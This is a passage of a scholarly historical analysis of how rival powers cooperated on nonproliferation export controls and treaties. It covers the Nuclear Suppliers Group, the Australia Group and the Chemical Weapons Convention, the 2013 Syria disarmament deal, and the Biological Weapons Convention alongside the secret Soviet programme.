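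Moscow had little to lose. It was not yet a major exporter, it already kept its enrichment technology to itself, and the proposed rules would not limit its own weapons. In the supplier game, its gain from selling was small. It had also done similar work with the Americans before. *Pages 4-9 from FCO 551200* (2023), a summary of a British file from 1973, records American and Soviet officials working through the Zangger list in Vienna, with the Soviet side proposing additions. Moscow then agreed to follow the list without joining the committee. Being the only communist government among American allies might have been a difficulty, so Washington was ready to promise that Moscow's allies could join later. East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia did so in 1976.

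None of this shows that the test changed Soviet thinking. Gromyko told President Ford that proliferation was "as important as it was ten years ago", which suggests that Soviet concern predated the test. The evidence is one-sided, however, because it comes from Western records of what Soviet officials chose to say.

### Paris

France was harder to persuade, although it was an American ally. It had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it regarded as discriminatory, and it decided nuclear exports case by case. In October 1974 American intelligence also reported that France was signing new export contracts, which Burr thinks were probably with Pakistan and South Korea.

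Washington could not go ahead without France, because West Germany would attend only if all the key suppliers did, and American officials expected Japan to take the same line. Washington's need for France grew in early 1975, when American officials learned that West Germany was about to sell nuclear technology to Brazil under safeguards they considered too loose. This is the problem of the outside supplier in the supplier game, with a Western country as the potential outsider.

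French diplomats feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves, and were equally afraid that the other members would isolate them. But France also had reasons to cooperate. It did not want new nuclear powers to reduce its standing, and it depended on the United States for highly enriched uranium. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing was also more worried about proliferation than American officials realised. Gerald Ford raised the matter with him at their summit in Martinique in December 1974, and months of secret talks followed.

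Kissinger settled the terms in April 1975. France obtained three promises:

- The group would decide by consensus, so nobody could outvote France.
- Decisions would not apply to contracts that suppliers had already signed.
- Meetings would be informal and confidential.

The promise of consensus meant that the rules could be no stricter than the most reluctant member would accept. American officials accepted this to get France to attend. The second promise kept France's planned reprocessing plant for Pakistan outside the new rules, so Washington had to oppose that sale separately. French motives are not fully known because France closed its nuclear archives indefinitely in 2008, and historians have to rely on what French officials told the Americans and the British.

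### What the suppliers agreed

The seven governments first met in London in late April 1975. (*Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal* gives the date as 23 April, whereas Burr gives the 25th.) The governments settled the guidelines that November. A buyer without nuclear weapons would have to promise not to use its purchases for any nuclear explosive, including a peaceful one. It would have to guard the material against theft and accept safeguards on any trigger-list items it bought. It could not resell items without similar assurances, or use an imported enrichment plant to enrich uranium above 20 percent without the supplier's consent. Suppliers also promised restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology and agreed to consult one another about sensitive cases.

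The Group adopted the Zangger Committee's trigger list and expanded it. The most important addition was technology, such as the know-how to run a centrifuge plant. France could accept the guidelines because they were not based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The hardest dispute was over how much of a buyer's nuclear industry inspectors should see. Project safeguards cover only the imported plant and the material that comes from it, while full-scope safeguards cover all of the buyer's nuclear facilities. Under project safeguards, India could import a power reactor, let inspectors into it, and go on making plutonium at CIRUS. Under full-scope safeguards, it would have to open CIRUS to inspectors too, or do without the import.

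Canada pressed hard for full-scope safeguards. Drawing on British archives, Stewart (2025) reports in *Finally a functional regime* that in mid-1975 British officials believed four of the seven suppliers supported these safeguards and two more would go along if France did. France refused, calling the demand "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations" on countries that had rejected the treaty. The British tried to get around this refusal with a "contamination" rule, which would place a plant under safeguards once safeguarded material had passed through it. France said a version of this rule would achieve nearly the same result as full-scope safeguards, but it would not have covered the weapons work of a buyer that kept that work strictly separate from its imports.

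The United States had included the substance of full-scope safeguards in its original proposals, but Kissinger would not risk losing France over them. Canada gave way, and France agreed only to consider the matter in future. The United States had also proposed making suppliers take part in running any enrichment or reprocessing plant they sold, but this became optional. George Vest, the American official who led much of the work, told Kissinger that the guidelines had closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from building a bomb on its own.

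### What the test changed

The exporters' talks would probably have happened in some form without India's test. The US government had chosen the countries and written most of the agenda by April 1974. When Kissinger asked Nixon to approve the plan, he cited the dangerous materials that would spread as nuclear industries and exports grew, and did not mention India. The test may have led Nixon to sign sooner, but the papers on the plan contain no sign of this.

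The bigger changes came in the months after the signature.

| | Plan of March and April 1974 | Initiative after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Separate or small-group talks | One conference of seven suppliers |
| Moscow | Last, if at all | One of the first two capitals to approach |
| Level | Agencies report on progress | Kissinger takes the main decisions |
| Nuclear explosives | Not among Rush's six objectives | Buyers must give up even peaceful ones |

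Only the ban on peaceful explosives can be traced directly to India's test. The other changes have more than one possible cause. Before the test, Washington was negotiating reactor sales to Israel, Egypt and Iran, which raised questions about safeguards in a region at war. The French and West German deals later added to the pressure. In the Oval Office, Kissinger presented the problem to Gromyko as one of competition among reactor sellers, and brought up India only after Gromyko had asked about Japan and Brazil.

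Still, Kissinger had been dismissive of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in June 1974 his deputy Joseph Sisco lamented that non-proliferation had lost high-level support under Nixon. By August, Kissinger was chairing meetings on it himself. Former officials credit India's test for the change. In interviews with ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections, Dean Rust called the test "a rude awakening", and Myron Kratzer remembered it turning opinion around in Congress and among senior policymakers. They were speaking more than twenty years later, but documents from that summer support their account, since the review Kissinger ordered was explicitly a response to India.

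This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows fairly well, because the test got officials the attention of a powerful secretary of state when they already had a proposal ready. It also supports Coe's point that the test exposed gaps in export rules, although officials had already noticed most of them. Without the test, a few Western exporters would most likely have reached narrower understandings on enrichment technology, more slowly, and the Soviet Union would have joined late. This is a guess based on the order in which the March plan proposed approaching other governments.

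### Lapse, and A. Q. Khan's purchases

The Group grew to fifteen members and then stopped meeting. In 1977 the new Carter administration pushed for full-scope safeguards, but France and West Germany resisted. France talked of leaving, arguing that the Group had done its work. In September the members agreed to publish the guidelines, partly to answer complaints from developing countries about a secret cartel. A working group met again in mid-1978, but the full Group did not meet again until 1991.

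Burr attributes the lapse mainly to the quarrel over full-scope safeguards. Stewart agrees that France was the obstacle, but puts more of the responsibility on Washington. Carter cared most about reprocessing and launched a separate international study of the nuclear fuel cycle, which gave everyone a reason to postpone the quarrel. Joseph Nye, the official in charge, later told Stewart that the study had sidelined the dispute.

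The Soviet Union, like West Germany and Britain, wanted more meetings. In April 1978 Soviet officials told the British that the Group should continue and that agreement on full-scope safeguards was important, according to *Pages 21-25 from FCO 66/1098* (2023). The Soviet position on this subject was closer to the American position than the French one was.

The lapse came at a bad time. In the mid-1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan brought home centrifuge designs from the British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium, and in 1977 Pakistan was buying parts across Europe. Many were dual-use goods, which the trigger list did not cover. One was the inverter, which controls the frequency of an electric current. Lifts and factory machines use inverters, and centrifuges use them at much higher frequencies. British officials knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be looking for inverters.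 They worried that treating every such sale as suspect would hurt British industry, but that trusting the stated use would let dangerous orders through.

Because the Group was not meeting, Britain had to ask other governments one by one to control exports of inverters. It approached eleven countries that made them or might do so. It left out the Soviet Union, even though officials recognised Moscow's "generally tough position" on proliferation. They feared that Pakistan might drift towards Moscow and that Soviet leaders would exploit what they learned of the dispute. The rivals had agreed on general rules with little difficulty, but they could not work together on the first urgent case because they were competing for influence over Pakistan. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Washington put its need for Pakistani help against the Soviet army ahead of its concern about Pakistan's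 bomb.

Some countries did tighten their controls on dual-use goods during the 1980s, but slowly and unevenly. By 1978 Pakistan had working centrifuges.

Stewart concludes from this history that the Group was incomplete in the 1970s and became a functioning regime only in the 1990s, while Burr considers it an important and lasting institution from the start. They agree on most of the facts, and whether the Group was an early success depends on how success is defined. It got rivals and allies to accept a common minimum in 1975, but until 1991 it was unable to respond when a buyer found a new route to the bomb.

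### Revival after Iraq

Members met again in The Hague in March 1991. Both historians give the exposure of Iraq's nuclear programme as the main reason, but the timing suggests a more gradual effect. The Gulf War had ended only days before, and inspectors did not uncover the full scale of the programme until that summer. Governments had therefore decided to meet because of earlier suspicions about Iraq's purchases. The inspectors' later findings help explain why the talks then moved quickly. A working group met four times in nine months, and by February 1992 members had agreed on controls for dual-use goods. Carlton Thorne, the American who chaired the working group, said that the war had brought the support needed for early agreement, but that the dual-use problem was already familiar.

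In April 1992 members also made full-scope safeguards a condition for significant new exports, seventeen years after France had rejected them. France had announced in 1991 that it would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which removed its old objection. The end of the Cold War also made its traditional independence in these matters less valuable. Several other suppliers, including the United States, already required full-scope safeguards under their own policies. For the first time, the Group set up regular meetings and a system for members to tell each other which sales they had refused. As in 1974, a shock led to quick agreement on proposals that officials already knew well, but this time France had also changed its position on the treaty.

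### The exemption for India, and China's answer

In September 2008 the Group exempted India from the full-scope condition. The United States had sought the exemption to complete a nuclear trade deal with India, by then a useful partner in balancing China. India agreed to separate its civilian and military plants, open the civilian ones to inspectors, and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Burr, writing for the National Security Archive, says the decision "haunts the nonproliferation regime".

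China had joined the Group in 2004 and could have blocked the exemption. It raised objections late in the negotiations, then let the decision pass. Soon afterwards it moved ahead with two more power reactors for its partner Pakistan, which did not accept full-scope safeguards either. China argued that the sale fell under an agreement older than its membership, and the United States disagreed but did not stop it. When India applied to join the Group in 2016, China refused consent and asked for common criteria for all countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including Pakistan. Each rival favored a friend over the Group's rules, whereas superpower collusion would predict that each would restrain its friends.

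India was still outside the Group in 2025, but Stewart described the Group that year as the main body through which exporters coordinate their nuclear sales. The United States, Russia and China all remain members, though relations between them are much worse than when China joined. The Group still decides by consensus, as Kissinger promised France in 1975, so any one of the three can block tighter guidelines or India's admission.

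## Iraq's chemical weapons and controls on precursors

The Soviet Union was one of the seven founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Ten years later, countries that exported chemicals formed a similar group in response to Iraq's gas attacks on Iran, but its members were all Western countries or Japan. The Soviet Union and the United States discussed the same danger with each other outside the group. This group is therefore evidence of how allies cooperate, and only the US-Soviet talks can show whether Iraq's attacks brought the rivals together.

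### What the UN investigators found

Iran reported Iraqi gas attacks as early as 1981, but Iraq did not use chemical weapons on a large scale until 1984. That year the UN Secretary-General sent experts to the battlefield. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990) reports that they found conclusive evidence of mustard gas, which burns the skin and lungs, and of a nerve agent that was probably tabun. Iran and Iraq had both joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of poison gas in war but not its production, storage or sale.

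The experts' report did not name the country responsible, although the *History* published by the Australia Group, the chemical exporters' group, says they found that Iraq had used the weapons. The evidence clearly pointed to Iraq by 1987, when a UN team gained access to both sides' war zones. Neither superpower was eager to press the matter. Moscow was Iraq's main arms supplier, and Washington was also leaning towards Iraq because it feared an Iranian victory. The Security Council did not threaten sanctions for further chemical attacks until August 1988, the month the fighting stopped. Two years earlier, the British government had put Iranian chemical casualties at 10,000 or more, according to the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 1987).

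Iraq made its chemical weapons itself but bought many of the ingredients, called precursors, abroad. Most of these have ordinary industrial uses, often in pesticides, so an order for one need not have looked suspicious. In the SIPRI yearbook, Lundin, Perry Robinson and Trapp (1988) wrote that firms in West Germany and the Netherlands were among those implicated in supplying Iraq with chemicals, equipment or know-how. Companies in Britain, France, Italy and Switzerland had also been accused, rightly or wrongly. Some firms did not know what they were contributing to, though others may have.

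### From separate controls to a common list

Western governments responded quickly but separately. In April 1984 the United States began to require export licences for five precursors, and it added three more in September. Other Western countries controlled four, according to Congress's auditing agency, GAO (1991). A buyer who could not get a chemical in one country could try a neighbouring country that did not control it. Each government was like the rival in the supplier game that holds back while another sells, because its own firms lost business and the danger remained.

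Australia saw that buyers were getting around the controls, and in April 1985 it proposed a meeting of the governments concerned. Fifteen countries met in Brussels that June. The Australia Group, as it became known, has no charter and decides by consensus. Its members meet in Paris to compare their rules and share information about buyers. Each member then applies the agreed measures through its own law. The WTO's *Australia Group* explains that applying the same measures stops buyers from exploiting differences between national rules.

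At first the members kept two lists. Every member had to require export licenses for the chemicals on the core list, which had eight entries in 1987. The longer warning list went to chemical companies, which were expected to watch for suspicious orders and report them to their governments. Many members also required licenses for some chemicals on the warning list, but they chose different ones. In February 1989 the European Community made controls on eight precursors binding on its members (Zagaris, 1989, *European Community Adopts Regulations on Exporting Precursors*).

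The common controls remained narrow for years. By the end of 1990, the Group had identified 50 useful precursors but agreed on worldwide controls for only 14. In May 1991, three months after the Gulf War against Iraq, its members agreed to control all 50 by the end of the year. As in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a second shock from Iraq pushed exporters to finish work they had left incomplete after the first.

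According to the Australia Group's *Background Paper*, a member refuses an export licence only if it has a particular concern that the buyer will divert the goods to weapons. In the American system that GAO examined in 1991, a computer first compared each application with lists of suspect buyers and destinations. If it found a match, investigators had to examine the case before anyone could approve the sale. A licensing officer then approved the application, rejected it, returned it or consulted other agencies. Occasionally, American officials abroad visited the buyer.

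Thiodiglycol is a precursor of mustard gas, but manufacturers also use it in ballpoint ink and photographic developer. A complete ban would have hurt many legitimate customers, so governments chose licences instead, and the Australia Group put the chemical on its core list. Determined buyers could easily avoid the licences. In 1988 American customs officers discovered illegal shipments from the United States to both Iran and Iraq. They seized 118 tons on its way to Iran, but six earlier shipments totalling 635 tons had already arrived. Customs made almost no spot checks of chemical containers at the docks, because it lacked staff who could identify and handle toxic cargo.

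The licensing figures are hard to interpret. Between March 1989 and February 1991, the US Commerce Department approved 294 applications to export precursors and refused none. Britain had granted about 20 licences for Africa and the Middle East by November 1986, and a minister told Parliament that all were for legitimate purposes (Hansard, 1986). Perhaps the need for a licence deterred dishonest buyers, or perhaps they got the chemicals without applying for one, as the thiodiglycol smugglers did.

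Lundin and colleagues thought that the controls might do little more than raise the cost of a weapons programme and give other governments earlier warning of it. There were already reports that Iraq was learning to make precursors from its own raw materials, which put more strain on its technical resources but reduced its need for imports. GAO counted more than 20 countries with chemical weapons programmes in 1991, up from about five in 1984, which gives no sign that the controls had stopped the spread. These counts deserve caution, however, because they came from intelligence agencies and American officials were using them to argue for new chemical weapons of their own.

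### The superpowers' separate talks

The Soviet-American talks began at the Geneva summit of November 1985, where Ronald Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev. In their joint statement of 21 November (Reagan Library, 1985), they promised to speed up work on a treaty banning chemical weapons and agreed "to initiate a dialogue on preventing the proliferation of chemical weapons".

The Soviet Union introduced export rules for chemicals on 23 January 1986. A foreign buyer of listed chemicals had to guarantee that they would not be used in weapons, and could not resell them without permission from the responsible Soviet trade association. The rules resembled those in the West, but Moscow adopted them unilaterally. American and Soviet officials discussed the spread of chemical weapons in Berne twice in 1986, but had announced no joint measures by the end of that year. They held further talks there in October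 1987.

Officials from the Soviet-led trade bloc also met in Leipzig in 1987 to discuss export rules similar to the Australia Group's. Bernauer calls the resulting arrangement the Leipzig Group and describes its coordination as limited. Lundin and colleagues speculate that the Berne talks may have linked the two groups. In December 1990, Soviet and East European officials discussed export controls with the Australia Group's members in London. By then communist rule had collapsed in most of Eastern Europe, and Hungary and Poland had advanced legislation on controls. The Australia Group now has 42 member countries and the European Union, but neither Russia nor China belongs to it.

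During the 1980s the rivals each restricted their own exports, supported by a joint statement and some talks. They did not form a common suppliers' group as they had for nuclear goods. One reason may be that the West needed Moscow less, since the companies known to have supplied Iraq were Western and their own governments could deal with much of the problem. Relations were also poor. The United States had accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxin weapons for use in South-East Asia, and communist governments regarded UN investigations of chemical attacks as part of a Western propaganda campaign.

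It is unclear how much Iraq's use of chemical weapons influenced the Soviet rules. Bernauer says that governments in both blocs began to adopt controls especially after it became clear that Iraq had used chemical weapons. But the Soviet rules came almost two years after the UN report, and only two months after the Geneva summit and eight days after Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, proposed an international agreement not to transfer chemical weapons to anyone. The timing suggests that Gorbachev's diplomacy was the immediate cause, and that Iraq had helped to put the spread of chemical weapons on his agenda.

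### The road to the Chemical Weapons Convention

Governments had been discussing a complete ban on chemical weapons since the late 1960s, and the United States and the Soviet Union had held their own talks on one from 1976 to 1980. The main obstacle was inspection, because a plant that makes pesticides can look much like one that makes nerve gas. In April 1984 the United States proposed a treaty under which inspectors could visit suspect government sites at 48 hours' notice, with no right of refusal. Moscow rejected this as too intrusive. It then changed its position step by step:

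| Date | What the Soviet Union accepted |
|---|---|
| 1982 | Routine inspections while countries destroyed their stockpiles |
| February 1984 | Inspectors stationed permanently at destruction sites |
| January 1986 | Early declaration of its stocks and production plants once a treaty took effect |
| February 1987 | Inspection of its stockpiles at declared locations |
| August 1987 | Short-notice inspections that it could not refuse |

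The first two Soviet concessions came before the UN report on Iraq, and the last one ended the deadlock over inspections. The treaty talks made only modest progress in 1984 and 1985, although Iraq's attacks were already widely known. Bernauer attributes the Soviet shift mainly to changes inside the Soviet Union and its allies. Moscow also accepted intrusive inspections for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which had nothing to do with Iraq. Gorbachev's reforms therefore explain the breakthrough much better than the Iran–Iraq war does.

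Washington grew less keen on its own proposal once Moscow had accepted it, as it had with the missile treaty. In 1990 it decided that some sensitive sites needed more protection from inspectors. By 1991 it wanted the inspected country to have up to seven days before letting inspectors in, and the final say over where they could go inside a site. The final chemical weapons treaty allows short-notice inspections but lets the inspected country negotiate how much the inspectors see. No member requested such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

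Meanwhile, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum in September 1989 on exchanging data and visiting each other's chemical weapons sites. That December the United States declared 29,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the Soviet Union 40,000. Some Western estimates had put the Soviet stock at 300,000 tonnes or more. In June 1990 the two countries agreed to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks.

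Part of this was shallow cooperation, as Downs and colleagues use the term. American law already required the army to destroy its old chemical weapons, which made up 80 to 90 percent of the stockpile. The Soviet Union said it had stopped production in 1987, and it had no plant that could destroy its stocks on the required scale. The agreement never came into force. But the United States did give up something it wanted when it stopped production in 1990. It had resumed production in 1987 after an 18-year pause, and in 1989 officials were considering whether to continue even after a worldwide ban took effect.

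The Iran–Iraq war gave both powers a reason to want other countries in the treaty. In March 1988, Iraq's gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja caused an international outcry. At their summit later that year, the two powers called on every country able to make precursors to adopt strict export controls. Governments met in Paris in January 1989 to reaffirm the ban on using chemical weapons. The meeting gave the treaty talks new impetus, but the next round produced no significant progress.

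Iraq's example also encouraged rearmament. The US Army's chief of staff told Congress in 1986 that American forces could face chemical attack in the Third World and needed chemical weapons to deter it. France planned a new chemical arsenal partly because it feared that other countries were acquiring one. In 1989, President George H. W. Bush proposed keeping the last 2 percent of the American stockpile until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined the treaty. Iraq's attacks had made Washington more interested in a worldwide ban but less willing to disarm completely before others did.

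Bush dropped this condition in May 1991 and promised that the United States would not use chemical weapons even in retaliation once the treaty was in force. Moscow readily agreed to drop the 2 percent. The United States had just defeated Iraq, which had chemical weapons but did not use them against the American-led coalition, so Washington may have seen less need for its own. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. As a verified treaty, it reached the highest degree of cooperation on the scale set out earlier. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017 and the United States in 2023, long after relations between them had broken down.

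Without the Iran–Iraq war, the United States and the Soviet Union would probably still have agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons, since both had old stocks and Gorbachev wanted arms control. They might have paid less attention to exports and to bringing in other countries. But if the Soviet Union had kept refusing inspections, Iraq's chemical attacks would most likely have led to export controls in each bloc and no treaty.

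### Two classes of state

Developing countries objected that export controls divided the world into two classes: those that wrote the rules and could keep chemical weapons, and those that needed permission even to buy the technology for a modern chemical industry. They had the same complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some also feared that the exporters would settle for controls and lose interest in a ban that applied to everyone.

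The Australia Group replied that licensing should not obstruct legitimate trade, and that export controls were no substitute for a universal ban. The approval figures support the first point. The second was convincing only if the great powers gave up their own weapons, which is why Bush's proposal to keep 2 percent of the US stockpile mattered so much. Developing countries objected that it would let the United States and a few others keep weapons denied to everyone else. America's Western allies also objected, because they thought it would discourage countries from joining the ban. When Washington and Moscow dropped the idea, they removed the developing countries' strongest ground for complaint.

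The controls stayed in place. The Convention forbids its members to help anyone acquire chemical weapons and restricts trade in listed chemicals, and the Australia Group argues that its members' licensing rules help them meet these obligations. But a country that has destroyed its weapons and accepted inspections may still need a licence under the rules of a group it does not belong to. India had long criticised such groups, but it joined the Australia Group in 2018.

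### Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The American government counted more than 1,400 dead, though other estimates were lower. The United States blamed the Syrian government, a Russian ally, and threatened air strikes, while Russia blamed the rebels. Yet on 14 September the American secretary of state, John Kerry, and the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, agreed on a framework for eliminating Syria's chemical weapons by the middle of 2014. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Security Council endorsed the plan.

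Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country on 23 June 2014. Danish and Norwegian cargo ships carried most of them, with Russian and Chinese warships among the escorts. An American ship neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous material at sea. The work continued despite the severe crisis between the United States and Russia over Russia's seizure of Crimea in March 2014.

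Russia had an immediate motive to help disarm its ally Syria, because the deal spared Syria an American attack. The case is therefore weaker evidence for the theory of superpower collusion than it first appears. The threat of force contributed at least as much to the agreement as the shock itself did. Earlier, smaller chemical attacks in Syria had led to no similar agreement when no American strike was imminent.

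The two powers had also been able to agree without settling who was to blame. The UN inspectors who confirmed the use of sarin at Ghouta, like those who went to Iran in 1984, did not name a culprit. But attackers began using chlorine, a common industrial chemical, in 2014, and the following year the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a team to identify those responsible. The team blamed Syrian government forces for several chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for attacks with mustard gas. In October 2017 it also held the government responsible for a sarin attack that had killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun that April, so Syria had evidently kept or rebuilt some of its chemical weapons capability.

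Russia vetoed five Security Council resolutions on chemical weapons in Syria during 2017. One would have imposed sanctions, and China vetoed it too. Another would have condemned the attack on Khan Shaykhun and demanded that Syria cooperate with investigators. The other three would have kept running the investigating team, which closed that November. In 2013 the Council had promised to act if Syria broke the agreement, but any penalty needed another vote, which Russia could veto.

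## Biological weapons: incidents, fears of spread and a treaty without inspection

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban biological weapons two decades before the ban on chemical ones. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or transfer such weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union was already expanding its own programme when it signed. No third party's attack or accident prompted the treaty. Such shocks came in the 1990s and in 2001, when the convention had long been in force and its members were trying to add inspections.

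### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 without asking for anything in return. The United States would destroy its stocks and do only defensive research. Nixon (1969) also endorsed the aims of a British draft treaty against biological warfare.

One popular explanation for Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons is an accident in March 1968, when a nerve gas test at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah killed between 3,000 and 6,000 sheep. Jonathan Tucker, an arms control specialist who reviewed a history of the American programme in *Biological warfare* (2000), doubts that the accident mattered much, because nerve gas is a chemical weapon. Nixon's choices support Tucker's view, since he gave up the biological arsenal but kept the chemical one. The sheep deaths may have added to public distrust of both programmes, but the accident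 was America's own and so was not a third-party shock.

The documents show the influence of the Vietnam War more clearly. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides there, which drew much criticism at home and abroad. According to documents collected in Wampler's *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001), Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a policy review in April 1969 because he expected the criticism to grow. Tucker thinks that Nixon may have hoped to deflect the critics while keeping the option to modernise chemical weapons, which the Pentagon valued more than biological ones. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* records that Laird told his staff to drop the term "CBW" because it lumped the two together.

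Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological warfare in a 1968 working paper, which The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018) traces through the later negotiations. The proposal gave Nixon something to endorse but gave the United States no reason to disarm first. It also helped create a deadline, because the UN General Assembly was debating the subject that autumn and the American ambassador there complained that he had no settled position to defend.

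That reason came from the review. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, told the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the memorandum prepared for Nixon rested on two arguments. The first was that the United States already had more reliable weapons for all its major military needs. The second was that it could not effectively discourage others from starting a biological programme if it kept its own, especially countries with no other means of mass destruction.

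In the summer of 1969, outside experts concluded that biological weapons added nothing to the nuclear deterrent. Slater (1969) reported this view to Henry Kissinger after a meeting of scientists and lawyers. By mid-November the State and Defense Departments both favoured a programme limited to defence and to guarding against technological surprise.

Meselson had been making the second argument since 1963, when an officer at Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons centre, told him that such weapons would be cheaper than nuclear ones. To Meselson this was the best reason to get rid of them. As he recalls in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he thought America should want strategic weapons to be so expensive that nobody else could afford them. He made a similar case at the time. *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare* reports that he told senators in April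 1969 that the weapons had advantages for poor and small countries without nuclear weapons, but not for nuclear powers. Tucker also considers the fear of a "poor man's atomic bomb" a plausible motive. He reads the renunciation as a misleading message to other countries that biological weapons were not worth the effort.

Biological weapons had little military value, so Nixon gave up little by closing the US programme. The war in Vietnam largely explains the timing of his decision. Fear that the weapons would spread best explains why he also backed a worldwide ban. The State Department's historians add that he hoped to ease Senate approval of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which the United States had never ratified.

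It is less clear how much the fear of spread influenced Nixon himself. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Meselson had written Kissinger a largely technical paper on toxins, and Kissinger later told him that the only section that had mattered to the president was the one on "the authority and credibility of the President".

The spread of these weapons to poor states was a third-party danger that officials foresaw without any shock. An argument was enough to change American policy, though it helped that the United States was giving up so little.

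### Moscow changes its position

The Soviet Union had insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, but on 30 March 1971 it proposed one on biological weapons alone. In a memorandum to Kissinger that day, Guhin called this a substantial shift and found the text very similar to the British draft. He thought Moscow expected the United States to ratify the Geneva Protocol soon, because the Soviet ambassador had hinted at a link. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological warfare, cites press reports that Moscow had timed the move for the opening of the Communist Party congress the same day. Neither explanation involves a third country. By August the two powers had submitted identical drafts.

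Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that these drafts left out two parts of the British text, a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification. Britain's verification provisions were modest, however, covering investigations after a complaint, mainly of use, rather than routine inspection. Moscow opposed foreign inspectors on its territory, and Washington had little reason to insist on them, since it had already given up biological weapons and thought they had little military use.

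Inspectors would also have had the difficult job of judging what research was for. Nixon's order allowed offensive work where it was necessary for developing defences. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how Soviet offensive and defensive research went on side by side, often in the same institutes. Coe and Vaynman expect this difficulty with any dual-use technology. The final treaty left complaints to the Security Council, where either superpower could veto action.

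The treaty was shallow cooperation for the United States, which had already done what it required. It required a great deal from the Soviet Union, which did not comply.

### The secret programme

According to Leitenberg, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, only months after the two powers had agreed on a treaty text. The programme grew to 40 or 50 facilities. Some belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and others to Biopreparat, a new, nominally civilian organisation.

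Moscow may have been motivated by a belief that the Americans were cheating too. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding false information to Soviet intelligence through a double agent, and after November 1969 they used him to suggest that an American offensive programme continued in secret. The White House learned of this only in 1971 and stopped it by the middle of that year. According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, the deception may have reinforced a belief Soviet officials already held. Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that it did not affect the decision. He also notes that the available Central Committee papers never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992 and so are weak evidence about 1971.

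The CIA kept a small stock of biological agents against Nixon's orders, which Wampler suggests was another source of suspicion. But Congress did not expose the stock until 1975, so it cannot explain a decision made in 1971.

Zilinskas looks for the cause inside the Soviet Union. By the late 1960s the old programme had stagnated, and one of its scientists later said that the military had considered ending it. Soviet biology was backward because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics in favour of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's theories. Ambitious scientists, led by Yuri Ovchinnikov, wanted to catch up with the West and won money for modern biology by stressing its military uses. General Yefim Smirnov, who had long promoted biological weapons, supported them. This account fits the timing better than fear of American cheating does, but it relies mostly on scientists who were not present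 when the leadership decided, and the Soviet documents from the time remain secret.

American work had also helped convince Soviet leaders that the weapons were useful. Some of the Soviet scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed said an American scientist's publications from the 1940s were the main reason the Soviet programme grew in the 1950s. This supports Meselson's warning that other countries learn from a great power's programme, although in this case the country that learned was a rival rather than a poor country.

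In April 1979 an accident at a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax, and at least 66 people died. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised the matter in March 1980, during the convention's first review conference, but the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect the site. Soviet authorities closed the plant and moved production to Kazakhstan. They had responded similarly in 1937, moving an institute to an island after one of its researchers unknowingly carried an infection to Moscow.

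Sverdlovsk, like Chernobyl, was a shock caused by one of the rivals, but Moscow could hide it for much longer because the release harmed only Soviet citizens. It led to accusations and denials but no new agreement.

The West learned the truth about the programme from the director of a leading Soviet laboratory, who defected to Britain in October 1989. In March 1990 the British and American governments privately demanded that Moscow close the programme, and by Leitenberg's count they pressed the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had accepted short-notice inspections for chemical weapons, denied that the biological programme existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. Leitenberg points out that Gorbachev was politically weak by then and that his generals habitually lied to him.

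Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but he left the officers who ran it in their posts. After further defections, Britain and the United States got Russia to sign the Trilateral Statement of September 1992, which promised access to military biological sites. Russian negotiators then argued over the terms until the talks ended in 1996. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

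American and European aid for converting the civilian institutes achieved more than the Trilateral Statement. It gave foreigners access to the institutes and reasonable assurance that the work there was now peaceful. The aid resembles the concession that a more exposed rival can offer in the supplier game, except that it could not buy access to the military laboratories.

Ed Regis, whose history Tucker reviewed, calls Nixon's renunciation naive because the Soviet Union cheated. Tucker finds this too harsh and thinks many more states would have pursued biological weapons if the United States had kept its own. Nobody can check that directly, but the two judgements are compatible, since the renunciation could have discouraged weaker states and still failed to restrain Moscow.

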